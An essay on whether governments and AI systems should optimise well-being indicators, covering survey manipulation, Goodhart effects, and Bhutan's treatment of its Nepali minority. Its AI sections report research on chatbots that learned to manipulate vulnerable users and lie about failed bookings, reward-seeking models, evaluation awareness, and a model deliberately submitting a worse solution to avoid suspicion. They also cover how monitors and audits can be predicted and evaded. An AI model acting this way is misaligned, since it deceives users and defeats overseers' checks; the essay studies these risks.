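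Defenders of well-being indicators can also reply that governments still use GDP, which faces the same pressures. This is a fair answer to anyone who would abandon well-being surveys and keep GDP. Martinez's results suggest that how much governments distort figures depends on whether outsiders can check them. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) similarly finds that cities overstated their GDP less where articles with specific economic data circulated on social media, while articles without such data made no difference. Frey and Gallus themselves would keep measuring happiness as one of many indicators, because a government would find it hard to manipulate them all. Frey and Stutzer also object to maximising happiness on democratic grounds, and their objection would apply even if no figures were manipulated.

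### When the score determines who gets paid

These defences are much weaker if money depends on the score. Developing countries want the UN's new indicators to influence who gets cheap loans. If that happened, a government could gain by making its people seem worse off than they are, and its citizens might go along with it. Outside surveys would not expose the exaggeration if respondents knew what the answers were for.

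The problem is worse for a single agency or supplier, because its score depends on fewer people. Adding 222 perfect scores to a national survey of 10,000 people with an average of 7 would raise the average by less than 0.07 points. At KORAIL, the same number of fake responses made up 15% of the total. An independent statistical office would not have helped much, because an outside organization already ran the railway's survey.

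Suppose the city hires a company to visit 400 older residents and pays it £13,000 for every WELLBY, the Treasury's price. Each resident enters her own life satisfaction score on a tablet while the visitor is in the room. If a friendly hint from the visitor adds half a point to everyone's score for a year, the company earns an extra £2.6 million. Residents may also have understated their satisfaction at the start to qualify for a visit. Both distortions make the visits look more effective, so they don't cancel out.

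With only 400 clients, a second survey would detect the distortion only if it were large. The city would do better to pay for completed visits and use the scores to decide what to investigate. It could have someone else choose whom to survey from the full list of residents, question them when no visitor is present, and keep individual answers out of decisions about who gets help. That last rule would remove a resident's reason to exaggerate, but a system meant to send visitors to the least satisfied people would lose the information it needs.

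## How does a learning system exploit a well-being target, and what limits the damage?

A learning system can make a well-being indicator unreliable even if nobody lies in the survey or tampers with the results. It tries many actions and repeats those that earn high scores, including any that score well without improving lives. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides such failures into four forms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

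### Four forms of the Goodhart effect

The regressional form comes from selecting on noise. Every estimate of a scheme's effect contains some error, so a search for the highest score favours schemes whose error happened to be in the right direction. Suppose the city's AI system scores possible visiting schemes by their effect on life satisfaction. The true effects average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and so do the errors. Half the variance of the scores is then noise. If both follow a bell curve:

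expected true gain = gain shown × (variance of true gains ÷ variance of scores) = gain shown × 0.5

| Schemes the system compares | Average gain shown by the top scheme | Average true gain from that scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.69 | 0.34 |

The top scheme delivers half of what its score shows, however many schemes the system compares, though a longer search still finds a better scheme. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this form as the easiest to beat and recommends a standard statistical correction, Bayes' rule. Here the city would halve every score. The correction matters most when some scores are noisier than others. If a scheme from a large trial shows a gain of 0.2 and only a fifth of the variance is noise, the city should expect 0.16. If a scheme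 from a tiny trial shows 0.3 and four fifths of the variance is noise, the city should expect only 0.06.

Noise does more damage if a few errors are enormous. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that how common extreme errors are determines whether pushing the measure further is useless (the weak version of the effect) or harmful (the strong version). Suppose one scheme in 10,000 scores five points too high because visitors fill in the tablet themselves, and that scheme makes residents less satisfied. A city comparing three schemes will have one like this among them about once in 3,300 comparisons. A system comparing a million schemes will find about 100 of them, and one of those will rank first.

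In the extremal form, the system pushes the proxy beyond the range in which it tracked the goal. The city's surveys might show that residents who go out more often are more satisfied, but include no one who goes out more than five times a week. A system that schedules fourteen outings a week will exhaust residents. The measuring instrument can also fail at the extreme. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The life satisfaction scale has a similar limit, because someone who already answers 10 cannot report any improvement.

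The causal form arises when the system acts on something that accompanies well-being but doesn't produce it. Happy people smile more, so smiling may be a reasonable proxy as long as nobody tries to increase it. If a phone app prompts its users to smile at the camera, the measure will rise without any improvement in their lives.

In the adversarial form, other people exploit the measure for their own ends, as the Korean railway staff did with their passenger survey. An AI system can create new opportunities for this. If it gives more money to lunch clubs whose members report high satisfaction, a club can get more by turning away unhappy applicants, and the clubs that accept them would get less.

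### What happens to the things an index leaves out

Even a perfectly accurate index can do harm if it is incomplete. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a system whose objective includes only some of the things people value. They prove that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted good it could have traded away will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could give up a little more of that good and use the freed resources to raise its objective, so it would not have settled.

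One example of the model is a platform that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. All four compete for users' limited attention, which the model represents by capping the sum of their squared scores at 100. Because well-being and diversity are hard to measure, the designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective. The table shows one possible course from an invented starting point, assuming that no score can fall below zero.

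| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Community well-being | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout, but total value rises and then falls. Someone who checked the platform midway would conclude that the objective was working.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which any incomplete objective eventually leaves people worse off than any level they care to name:

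- People always prefer more of each good, and the system's objective always rises with more of each good it includes.
- Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one good means less of another.
- Moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. This holds, for example, if each further gain is worth less compared with what it costs.
- At least one omitted good can fall low enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere.
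- The system keeps going until its objective is as high as it can be.

The fourth condition matters in the example. If all four scores had started at 3, total value would have started at 12, and the final value of 14.1 would still have been an improvement.

Suppose a city's index covers health, safety and life satisfaction but not privacy. Sensors in people's homes would detect falls, cameras would deter burglars, and software that read residents' messages could identify the lonely. As long as each further intrusion raises the index, maximising it favours more intrusion. The theorem's assumptions may not hold completely, since a fourth sensor in the same kitchen might detect no extra falls. Residents who object to the sensors may also report lower satisfaction, which would give privacy some indirect weight, but only if they know they are being watched.

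An index can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that rewarding a means even slightly, alongside the end it serves, can produce severely misaligned behaviour. In its main example, reaching the end earns a large reward but brings a long wait before the next chance, so the system earns more by staying at the means and collecting small rewards indefinitely. Similarly, an AI financial adviser built on an index that counts both savings and life satisfaction could keep telling a family to postpone a trip that would use up years of savings. Many well-being indices include income, which most people want mainly for what it buys. Bhutan's index limits this problem by ignoring income above a threshold.

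### Changing the answer without improving the life

A survey measures well-being by asking people about it, and a chatbot or a visiting scheme can influence what they say. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "metric manipulation" for raising a measure directly without affecting the goal, as when a teacher alters students' grades. A system that learns by trial and error can do this without planning to, by varying its actions and repeating those that are followed by higher scores.

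A learning system could start by exploiting the timing of the question. A chatbot that asks about life satisfaction just after a pleasant conversation will record higher answers than one that asks on a Monday morning. Gallup's experience with political questions suggests that what people were thinking about a moment earlier can affect their answers more than a financial crisis does.

The system could also influence who responds. Suppose an app has 900 users who would answer 7 and 100 who would answer 3, for an average of 6.6. If the system learns not to show the question to half of the unhappy users, the average rises to 6.8. This increase is about four times the 0.05 points that a company might hope to gain from a better product.

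A system can also raise scores by changing how people use the scale, for instance by encouraging gratitude. This is harder to detect because a user who now rates the same life a 7 instead of a 5 is answering honestly and would give the same answer to any other survey.

Lowering someone's expectations is harder to judge, because the person may really feel better. An AI housing adviser might persuade a tenant that nobody on her income gets a dry flat, so that she minds the damp less. A counsellor who helps a man come to terms with an incurable illness also lowers his expectations, and most people would call that good care. The cases differ because the tenant's flat could be repaired, and because the man would probably approve of how the counsellor changed his mind. A life-satisfaction score captures neither difference, so a WELLBY gained through resignation counts as much as one gained by fixing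 the damp.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, make a similar objection to systems that learn from people's preferences. Choice data look the same whether a choice results from a lasting value, social pressure or an addiction. Economists have tried to exclude distorted choices, but Edelman and colleagues argue that deciding which choices are distorted already requires a view of what is good for people. They want AI systems to use richer descriptions of values that would distinguish a change of mind a person would endorse on reflection from one produced by manipulation. They acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical, so a city could not yet buy a system that makes the distinction reliably.

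### Chatbots that learned whom to manipulate

The clearest experiment on this problem used approval of single conversations as the target, not life satisfaction. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. This small language model had already had safety training. They repeatedly collected conversations and ratings, then trained the model on both.

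Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In conversations that resembled therapy, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted that encouragement. In another setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see what the tool had done. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about whether the user should travel at all. Raising doubts resembles the housing adviser's tactic, because it makes the user want less.

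Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else suitable advice. When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

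Language models generated these simulated users' feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how often real people would reward such advice. Williams and colleagues cite a separate study in which models trained on real people's ratings learned to mislead those people about whether answers were correct. Williams and colleagues also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce more harm than training over one or two steps. Their results are therefore stronger evidence for quick manipulation than for the lowering of expectations over months.

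### Newer evidence on systems that seek reward

Training can also strengthen habits that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the spread of such traits follows an equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that can be read off an answer, such as flattery:

change in how common the trait is = covariance between the trait and how much training multiplies each answer's probability

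Suppose half of a chatbot's answers flatter the user. If a round of training makes each flattering answer 1.2 times as likely and every other answer 0.8 times as likely, flattery rises from 50% to 60%. This happens even if training rewards useful advice, as long as the useful answers also tend to flatter. Soubki and colleagues tested the equation behind this calculation on a very small language model that did arithmetic with hints from a user, some of them wrong. They rewarded only correct answers, and the equation closely tracked changes in how far wrong hints swayed the model. A city could use the same calculation to monitor a trait, but only if it had already identified that trait as a concern.

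A more capable model may learn to work out what earns a high score from its grader, the automated process that evaluates it. This is hard to detect, because a model that aims to do the task well and one that aims for a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards good work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents stating the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

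The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. More training made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. If an AI system for home visits developed the same tendency, its treatment of residents could depend on what it believed the city was measuring.

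These were unreleased versions of one model, and the tests mostly involved coding. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), an informal replication, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking therefore seems to depend on the model or on how developers train it. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026) offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make traits more common, which may help explain the difference.

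### Defences that rely on checking the results

One defence is to keep some indicators out of training. The city could train its system on residents' tablet scores and separately track, for example, how often residents see their friends. If the scores rise while residents see their friends less often, officials should suspect that the scores no longer reflect well-being.

Williams and colleagues' results show how a held-back indicator can fail. They ran standard tests for flattery and toxic language, which were not used in training, and the manipulative models often scored no worse than before. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference in scores disappeared. Adding safety examples to the training improved some models' scores on these tests, but those models still gave harmful advice. A held-back indicator therefore has to measure something close to the likely harm, and the city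 has to examine it separately for vulnerable residents. If 2% of people lose two points of life satisfaction, the overall average falls by only 0.04 points, and detecting that would take about 39,000 people in each group. The city must also avoid retraining the system every time the held-back indicator falls, because doing so would gradually make the indicator part of the target.

Fresh surveys by an outside body stop the system from choosing a flattering moment or leaving out unhappy people, provided it controls neither the date nor the sample. But if residents' expectations or use of the scale have changed, their answers to the outside survey will be affected too. Questions with the same right answer for everyone, such as how dark a circle is, would reveal part of a shift in scale use. No experiment has yet tested whether outside surveys prevent an AI system from exploiting a well-being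 target, so the case for them rests on reasoning and on experience with human organisations.

A staggered rollout, district by district, exposes fewer people to a harmful system at first. It also gives the city a comparison group, and there is good evidence that randomised comparisons can isolate a system's effect. But the comparison ends when the last district gets the system. A few districts that never get it, or get it years later, would let the city detect harm that appears more slowly.

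Revising the objective on a schedule has the most theoretical support. In the platform example, revenue and engagement were the right targets at first because the platform had so little of them, but they became the wrong ones after the midpoint. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can keep improving their situation by regularly changing the objective to whatever currently benefits them most for the resources it uses. The proof assumes that the system changes the world slowly relative to the time between revisions, wastes nothing, and doesn't obstruct the people who revise its objective. If the system can waste resources, people can't guarantee a better outcome than they would get by switching it off immediately. People also need to know what they currently lack, including things that no indicator measures. A yearly revision would be too slow for a ranking system that changes what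 millions of users see within a week.

All four defences are weaker against a system that can predict the audit. If the outside survey takes place every November, the system can save its most enjoyable visits for October. If it can tell which districts officials are comparing, it can behave well in those districts, and if it can tell when they will next revise its objective, it can behave well until then. Højmark and colleagues point out that a system that seeks a grader's approval only to reach some other goal has no reason to keep seeking it once the grader loses its influence.

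Current models already have some of the necessary abilities. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think-tank report, notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but revealed this in only 2.3% of interactions. OpenAI has found that models in training reason, sometimes wrongly, about whether they are being tested and what the test rewards. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case in which one of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models gained access to the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

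A survey of residents is harder for the system to anticipate than a laboratory test, because it need not expose the system to anything unusual. Officials can choose the sample and dates at random after the visits, and keep both out of data the system can read. The system would then have to treat everyone well all the time to be sure of a good result. However, random dates do not help if the system has lowered everyone's expectations.

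### Defences that restrict the system

Some limits hold whether or not anyone checks the results. The city could replace "as much as possible" with "enough", so that further gains in an indicator add nothing to the system's score, or forbid certain losses outright, as the conditions for Return on Flourishing do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a system leaves everything outside its objective exactly as it was, every gain in a correctly weighted objective is a real gain. But designers would have to prevent changes to things they haven't listed. One approach is to restrict a system's overall impact on the world, but this is still hard to do reliably.

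Limiting one harmful behaviour can also push a system towards another. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking example, this stopped the first model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it then learned to talk users out of travelling, which the second model often failed to recognise as harmful.

Limits are most reliable when they don't require anyone to judge the system's behaviour. A system with no connection to microphones in people's homes cannot listen to them, even if it can predict exactly when the next audit will be. But a rule that it must keep a privacy score above 6 creates another number to exploit. Many harms, including lowered expectations, cannot be prevented by removing a connection in this way.

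Mild optimisation limits how hard the system searches. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several works that propose restricting optimisation to reduce the harm from badly specified objectives. One method is to take a large set of ordinary plans, such as those the city's staff might have written, and choose one at random from the top-scoring 10%.

In the earlier example, one scheme in 10,000 scored far too high because visitors filled in the tablet themselves. A system that picks the top scheme out of a million will almost certainly choose one of these. If it picks at random from the best 10%, the chance is about one in 1,000, because the 100,000 schemes it can choose from include at most 100 flawed ones. However, among schemes without the flaw, picking at random from the best 10% would give an average true gain of about 0.12 points, compared with 0.34 for the top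 scheme.

This protection relies on arithmetic rather than an audit, so a system gains nothing by predicting audits. But it does depend on the source of the plans, because flawed schemes are rare among plans that experienced staff would write but may be common in a list produced by a system that has already learned what raises the score.

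## Is it legitimate to govern by well-being indicators?

A government might be wrong to maximise a well-being indicator even if the indicator were accurate and impossible to manipulate. Economists and philosophers disagree about who may decide what counts as a good life, and about how far a government may make some people worse off to benefit others.

### The case for asking people

Every budget implies a view of what matters. A council that closes a counselling service to widen a road has put saving drivers' time above relieving patients' distress, even if nobody on the council would say so. *Wellbeing as the Goal of Policy* (2021) argues that policymakers with several objectives need one overarching criterion for weighing them, and that the population's well-being is the most reasonable one. On this view, a government should state its criterion openly and ask people how their lives are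 going.

In *A Happy Choice*, Frijters, Clark, Layard and colleagues (2019) make a detailed case for governing by well-being. They prefer life satisfaction to other measures partly on political grounds, because it ranks people's own judgement of their lives above that of officials. A ministry that counts police officers or exam passes is pursuing something that citizens may not care about.

Under their proposal, elected politicians would still set the total budget. Officials would rank policies by the extra life satisfaction each produces per pound, then fund them from the top of the list until the money ran out. The last policy funded sets the return that any new proposal has to beat. If that policy produces one WELLBY for every £2,500, a new £1 million scheme has to produce more than 400 WELLBYs. Frijters and colleagues would judge taxes and regulations in a similar way, by adding up their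 effects on everyone's happiness.

Frijters and colleagues don't claim that the well-being measure is perfect. The quality-adjusted life year was crude when health officials first used it, and they improved it over decades. Frijters and colleagues also cite evidence that well-being predicts votes for the governing party better than the state of the economy does. That suggests voters reward governments for raising well-being, but it doesn't show that they have agreed to let officials maximise it. People also vote on corruption, national independence and the treatment of minorities.

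### May the state choose a conception of the good life?

Many liberals think a state should protect people's rights and leave them to decide what makes life worth living. Some libertarians see well-being policy as a threat to freedom. *Happiness and Public Spending* calls the happiness metric a new form of social engineering and warns of government by pollsters. In *The dangers of happiness*, the economist Paul Ormerod worries about the frequent claim that people are bad judges of what makes them happy, because it gives experts an excuse to overrule them.

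Life satisfaction meets part of this objection, since survey respondents judge their lives by their own values. Governing by it still assumes that satisfaction is what counts. Frijters and colleagues describe an experiment that offered people pairs of options, such as a higher income with less sleep or a lower income with more. Respondents said which option would give them a happier life and which they would choose. Most gave the same answer to both questions. The share who chose the option they expected to make them less happy exceeded a quarter in only one of 17 scenarios, but even a tenth of a country is a lot of people. A man who looks after his disabled brother may not want to move away, even if he knows he would be more satisfied if he did.

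The philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius offer another reply. They argue that policy should promote whatever the people it serves see as good for them, whether that is pleasure or excellence, without adopting a theory of well-being of its own. They mean people's values, not every passing preference. The city with the visiting scheme could follow this advice by offering a devout resident a lift to church and a chess player an opponent.

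Many decisions can't be tailored like this, such as whether a town closes its high street to cars on Sundays. Some philosophers also doubt that policy advice can avoid taking a view of well-being, because treating people's values as a guide to what is good for them is already such a view. Still, a government can be more or less neutral. Bhutan's index, which scores people lower if they consider the official code of conduct unimportant, is less neutral than a question about life satisfaction.

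Smoking shows how hard it is to apply people's own standards. Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, cites an American study in which higher cigarette taxes made likely smokers happier. His own research with a colleague found the opposite for taxes in the European Union. It also found that smokers who wanted to quit were more satisfied with their lives where there was a comprehensive smoking ban. A ban may therefore help some smokers quit who already wanted to. It doesn't help smokers who don't want to quit, but a government that maximised average well-being would still impose it if others gained more than those smokers lost.

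### Contentment in bad conditions

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum object that people deprived for a long time learn to expect little. Sen's best-known evidence is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said their health was poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, though they were probably more deprived. Nussbaum describes malnourished women in southern India who lacked reliable clean water and were not angry about it until they learned about their situation through a government programme. An AI system that sent help wherever dissatisfaction was greatest would miss these women.

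Adaptation is rarely complete, however. Frijters and colleagues report that people who are unemployed, ill or exposed to more pollution tend to be less satisfied with their lives. The objection also conflicts with the demand for neutrality. If a woman says she is satisfied, an official who decides that she is deprived overrules her, but one who takes her at her word may neglect her. Objective indicators offer a partial way out, because they would still show that a district with contented residents and contaminated wells needs clean water.

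Stutzer asks whether a government should tax people more if they adapt to taxes more easily. Suppose a tax would lower each of two men's life satisfaction by 0.2 points. One would recover after three months and lose 0.05 WELLBYs, while the other would take two years and lose 0.4. A system that minimised lost WELLBYs would tax the first man because he recovers faster. Stutzer argues that maximising well-being cannot settle whether this is acceptable, so people have to decide it when they agree on the basic rules of government.

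### Do experts replace voters?

Singh and Alexandrova (2020), in *Happiness economics as technocracy*, reject three assumptions that they find in Frijters and colleagues' case: that policy should rest on each factor's net effect on happiness, that well-being policy should be technocratic and centralised, and that the only credible critics are people who don't value happiness. Singh and Alexandrova also value happiness, but want well-being science and policy to be pluralistic, sensitive to context and participatory.

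The charge of centralisation is only partly fair. Frijters and colleagues want councils, firms and communities to run their own experiments, and a central body to collect and share the results. They compare this body to Kew Gardens, which once gathered reports on where new plants had thrived across the British Empire. But everyone would report results in the same unit, and a community that cared about something else would have to argue against the measure.

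Experts also disagree about what raises well-being. Stutzer cites two studies of a 1972 British reform that kept pupils in school for an extra year. One found that the reform raised life satisfaction, and the other found a decrease. Frijters and colleagues include the second result in their table of key findings. Neither study would be strong evidence about the effect of starting school a year earlier. In a public debate, opponents can point out such weaknesses before anyone acts on a finding, whereas a decision rule would turn the estimate into policy without that debate.

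Stutzer's main objection is that maximising an index reduces citizens to "metric stations", which supply readings while someone else decides. People also care about how decisions are made, and economists call the benefit they get from a good process procedural utility. Stutzer cites an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages that randomly assigned the choice of development projects to either representatives or a direct vote of all villagers. The chosen projects hardly differed, but villagers who had voted directly were much more satisfied with the choice, expected to benefit more and were more likely to consider it fair.

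An advocate of well-being policy could reply that the index can include this benefit. Stutzer and Frey found that direct democracy is more strongly associated with life satisfaction among citizens, who can vote, than among foreigners living in the same place. But if a government kept votes only because they raised satisfaction, it could replace them with anything that did so more cheaply, such as a chatbot that left people feeling heard. Frijters and colleagues suggest asking citizens how much weight to give the miserable, but this doesn't satisfy Stutzer either, because citizens who fill in a questionnaire are still only supplying data.

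He would use well-being research to diagnose problems and compare possible remedies, and treat the findings as one argument among others in democratic debate. That allows monitoring and appraisal but rules out having a government maximise a national index. It may not rule out narrower uses. If a city's voters approved a system that optimised home visits within a fixed budget, and could end it at the next election, they would be using a well-being indicator for a purpose they had chosen.

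### Is unhappiness a personal fault?

In *The Political Economy of Unhappiness*, the sociologist William Davies describes unhappiness as a cost that contemporary capitalism imposes on society. Britain's pre-2010 Labour government responded to such unhappiness in part with a programme that made cognitive behavioural therapy more widely available through the health service. Layard stressed the programme's economic significance. Edgar Cabanas and Eva Illouz argue in *Manufacturing Happy Citizens* that the happiness industry teaches people to hold themselves responsible for how they feel. For example, a warehouse worker exhausted by night shifts might get a resilience course and go back to the same shifts.

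Well-being statistics can make helping people cope look more effective than improving their conditions. Frijters and colleagues report that income accounts for only about 10% of the differences in British adults' life satisfaction that their model explains. Relationships and physical and especially mental health account for much of the rest, so the researchers see mental health and relationships as the easiest places to make gains. But the model explains only 19% of all the differences, and comparing people within one country cannot detect the effect of something they all share. For example, if every warehouse has the same night shifts, the shifts explain none of the differences in life satisfaction between warehouse workers. The workers' differing ability to cope explains a great deal, so a coping course looks like the solution even if the shifts make all of them less satisfied.

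This is a good reason not to set priorities by such comparisons alone, but it is a weak argument against therapy, because someone who is depressed needs help now, whatever the cause. Well-being research has also supported demands for economic change. Frijters and colleagues conclude that recessions hurt people mainly through unemployment and much less through lost consumption, which strengthens the case for protecting jobs.

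Much depends on what an AI system can change. An app that can only send messages to warehouse workers, not alter their shifts, will select the message that makes them feel best. If the workers' union also saw the results, it could use them to argue for different hours.

### Bhutan's Nepali-speaking minority

Ormerod claims that discrimination against Bhutan's Nepali-speaking minority makes the majority happier. He cites no survey, and the first GNH index came almost two decades after the main events, so nobody can check the claim. Still, the case shows how a national average could hide harm to a minority.

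Ethnic Nepalis, most of them Hindu, began settling in Bhutan in the nineteenth century. Human Rights Watch reports that many qualified for citizenship under a 1958 law and that some joined the cabinet, the army and the courts. By the late 1970s, the country's Buddhist elite saw the growing number of ethnic Nepalis as a threat. New laws in 1977 and 1985 made citizenship harder to get, and in 1988 the government held a census only in the south. Ethnic Nepalis had to prove that they had lived in Bhutan in 1958. Officials refused papers from 1957 or 1959 and disregarded citizenship cards that the state had issued after the previous census.

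In January 1989, the king who had introduced Gross National Happiness ordered all citizens to follow Driglam Namzha, the code of conduct that is now one of the index's 33 indicators. Anyone who went out without the traditional dress risked a fine or prison. A month later, the government removed Nepali from the curriculum of southern schools. After mass protests in September and October 1990, the authorities arrested thousands of people, closed every school in the south and suspended health services there. By the end of the year, they had begun forcing people to leave.

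The U.S. Committee for Refugees' *World Refugee Survey 2000* estimated that 125,000 refugees from Bhutan were living in neighbouring countries in 1999, 110,000 of them in Nepal. Amnesty International's *Bhutan Human Rights* puts the number in Nepal's camps at over 100,000, equal to about a sixth of Bhutan's population.

Bhutan's government gave a different account. In 1993 its home ministry wrote that the southern problem was "neither a movement for democracy nor an issue concerning human rights", but an attempt by illegal immigrants to become a majority and take power. There was a precedent in the nearby kingdom of Sikkim, which had become part of India in 1975 after a referendum in which Nepali migrants, who outnumbered the Buddhist Sikkimese, played a decisive part. According to Human Rights Watch's *Last Hope*, Bhutan also maintains that most of the refugees left voluntarily and gave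 up their citizenship.

The refugees say that officials made them sign "voluntary migration forms". One young man told Human Rights Watch that soldiers came to his house many times, that his mother gave her thumbprint, and that the man who photographed the family told him to smile and show his teeth. It is hard to call a departure voluntary when the alternative was prison. The fear of sharing Sikkim's fate may explain why the government acted, but not why someone with papers from 1957 and 1959 should count as a foreigner. In 2001 Bhutan and Nepal jointly screened the 12,173 residents of one camp, but they allowed no independent monitoring, according to a chronology on the website Bhutanese Refugees.

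The World's *Nepalese immigrants look home* (2011) reports that Western countries had taken in almost half of the 107,000 people in the camps by August 2011. About 6,500 were still there in June 2026 and mainly wanted to go home, according to Portel (2026) in the Nepali newspaper *Kantipur*. They lack access to jobs and banking, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal’s remaining Bhutanese refugees seek legal recognition* (2026).

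### What could the index have shown?

If Bhutan had used today's index in 1990, the results for the southern districts might have fallen, provided people dared to answer a government interviewer honestly. But the index would have missed much of what was happening. Closing a school doesn't reduce the years of schooling adults have already completed. Fundamental rights are one of 33 indicators and carry only about 1% of the weight. The decree on dress could even have raised scores on the Driglam Namzha indicator by making the code more widely practised.

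Once the refugees crossed the border, the survey would no longer have counted them. The table shows the effect on average life satisfaction in an invented country with 500 people in the majority and 100 in a minority.

| | Majority | Minority | Average of residents | Average of all 600 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the expulsion | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.75 | 5.75 |
| After it, if the majority doesn't care | 6.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
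| After it, if the majority is pleased | 6.4 | 3.0 | 6.4 | 5.83 |

Expelling the minority raises the average well-being of the remaining residents whether the majority is indifferent or pleased. Counting everyone who lived in the country at the start corrects this if the majority is indifferent. If the majority is pleased, the total still rises, because its 500 members gain 200 points between them while the minority loses 150. Giving extra weight to the worst off would reverse that result, but a larger or more enthusiastic majority could reverse it again, unless the rule always put the worst-off person first. If expelling people is wrong however many others enjoy it, the prohibition has to be separate from the well-being calculation.

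Bertelsmann Stiftung reports that government policy still discriminates against Nepali speakers who stayed in Bhutan, and that people who fail to get a security clearance can lose access to jobs, education and foreign travel. These Nepali speakers would still be hard to find in the statistics. The 2017 census did not ask about language, ethnicity or religion, so it can't be used to check directly whether a Gross National Happiness (GNH) survey includes enough of them. Rival surveys could guard against a misleading official index, but groups that work on refugees or human rights cannot operate legally in the country.

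### What automation changes

Parliament can question a minister who justifies a policy by an index, but an AI system makes thousands of small decisions that nobody announces. In the city with the visiting scheme, a woman who gets no visitor won't know that the system ranked her 401st or which of her answers put her there, and the staff may not know either. Bhutan's census takers applied their rule about 1958 without software. A family with papers from 1957 and 1959 had a good case, but officials would not accept it. A program would apply the same rule faster, and the family might have no official to plead with.

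A system that picks individuals also needs more personal data, including each person's health, moods and friendships, whereas a national survey can question a random sample and publish only averages. Frijters and colleagues suggest that researchers use deep learning to estimate well-being from Facebook data and images, subject to data protection and ethical considerations, because very large samples can reveal small effects. In *Spatialising happiness economics*, the geographer Jessica Pykett (2022) sees a new "spatial science of emotions" emerging and urges researchers to pay more attention to public well-being and less to subjective well-being.

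Stutzer thinks that people who feel like parts in an engineering problem may resist, for example by giving careless survey answers. Residents can skip a survey question, but they can't withhold an answer this way if the system infers their mood from their messages.

Private platforms raise a further problem because users cannot vote out the people who run them. In 2018, Facebook's managers decided that people should have more meaningful interactions, and users had no formal say. Every ranking system has some objective, so the argument for well-being policy also gives a company a good reason to choose well-being over clicks, but it doesn't show that the company should define well-being alone. Users who object can leave, but leaving doesn't protect them from the platform's wider effects.

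### Shared decisions and fixed limits

One remedy is to write the indicators with the people they will measure, which researchers call co-production. In *Respecting the subject in wellbeing public policy*, Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues (2022) want to move beyond the perspective of a social planner, an imagined official who arranges society from above to make it as well off as possible. Fabian and Alexandrova have also worked with staff at Turn2us, a British charity for people in financial hardship, and with people who had experienced hardship, to define what it means to thrive in that situation.

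Such people may point out things that an economist would miss, like the humiliation of proving one's poverty to one office after another. However, each group may produce a different list. If older residents, young parents and refugees each write their own indicators, a city can judge each service by what its users care about but can't add the results together. A system that divides one budget among the three groups would still need a common measure or a political decision.

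The Bennett School of Public Policy (2021) summarises a related principle, that citizens themselves must decide what counts as a "better" choice when the government steers them. It pairs this with a requirement to keep every option available, as when shops hide cigarettes but still sell them. Many well-being policies don't easily meet that requirement. For instance, a school that teaches emotional skills to a whole class can't leave each pupil's timetable unchanged.

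Citizens' assemblies bring together randomly selected people to study a question and make recommendations. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens considered the constitutional ban on abortion and recommended changing it. Two thirds of voters then approved removing the ban in a 2018 referendum. A city could ask an assembly to decide how much priority its visiting system should give to the most isolated residents. Random selection would avoid the bias of a website where mostly young people volunteer their weights, and members would hear from people who disagree with them. The assembly would need to meet again when the system or the city's needs changed.

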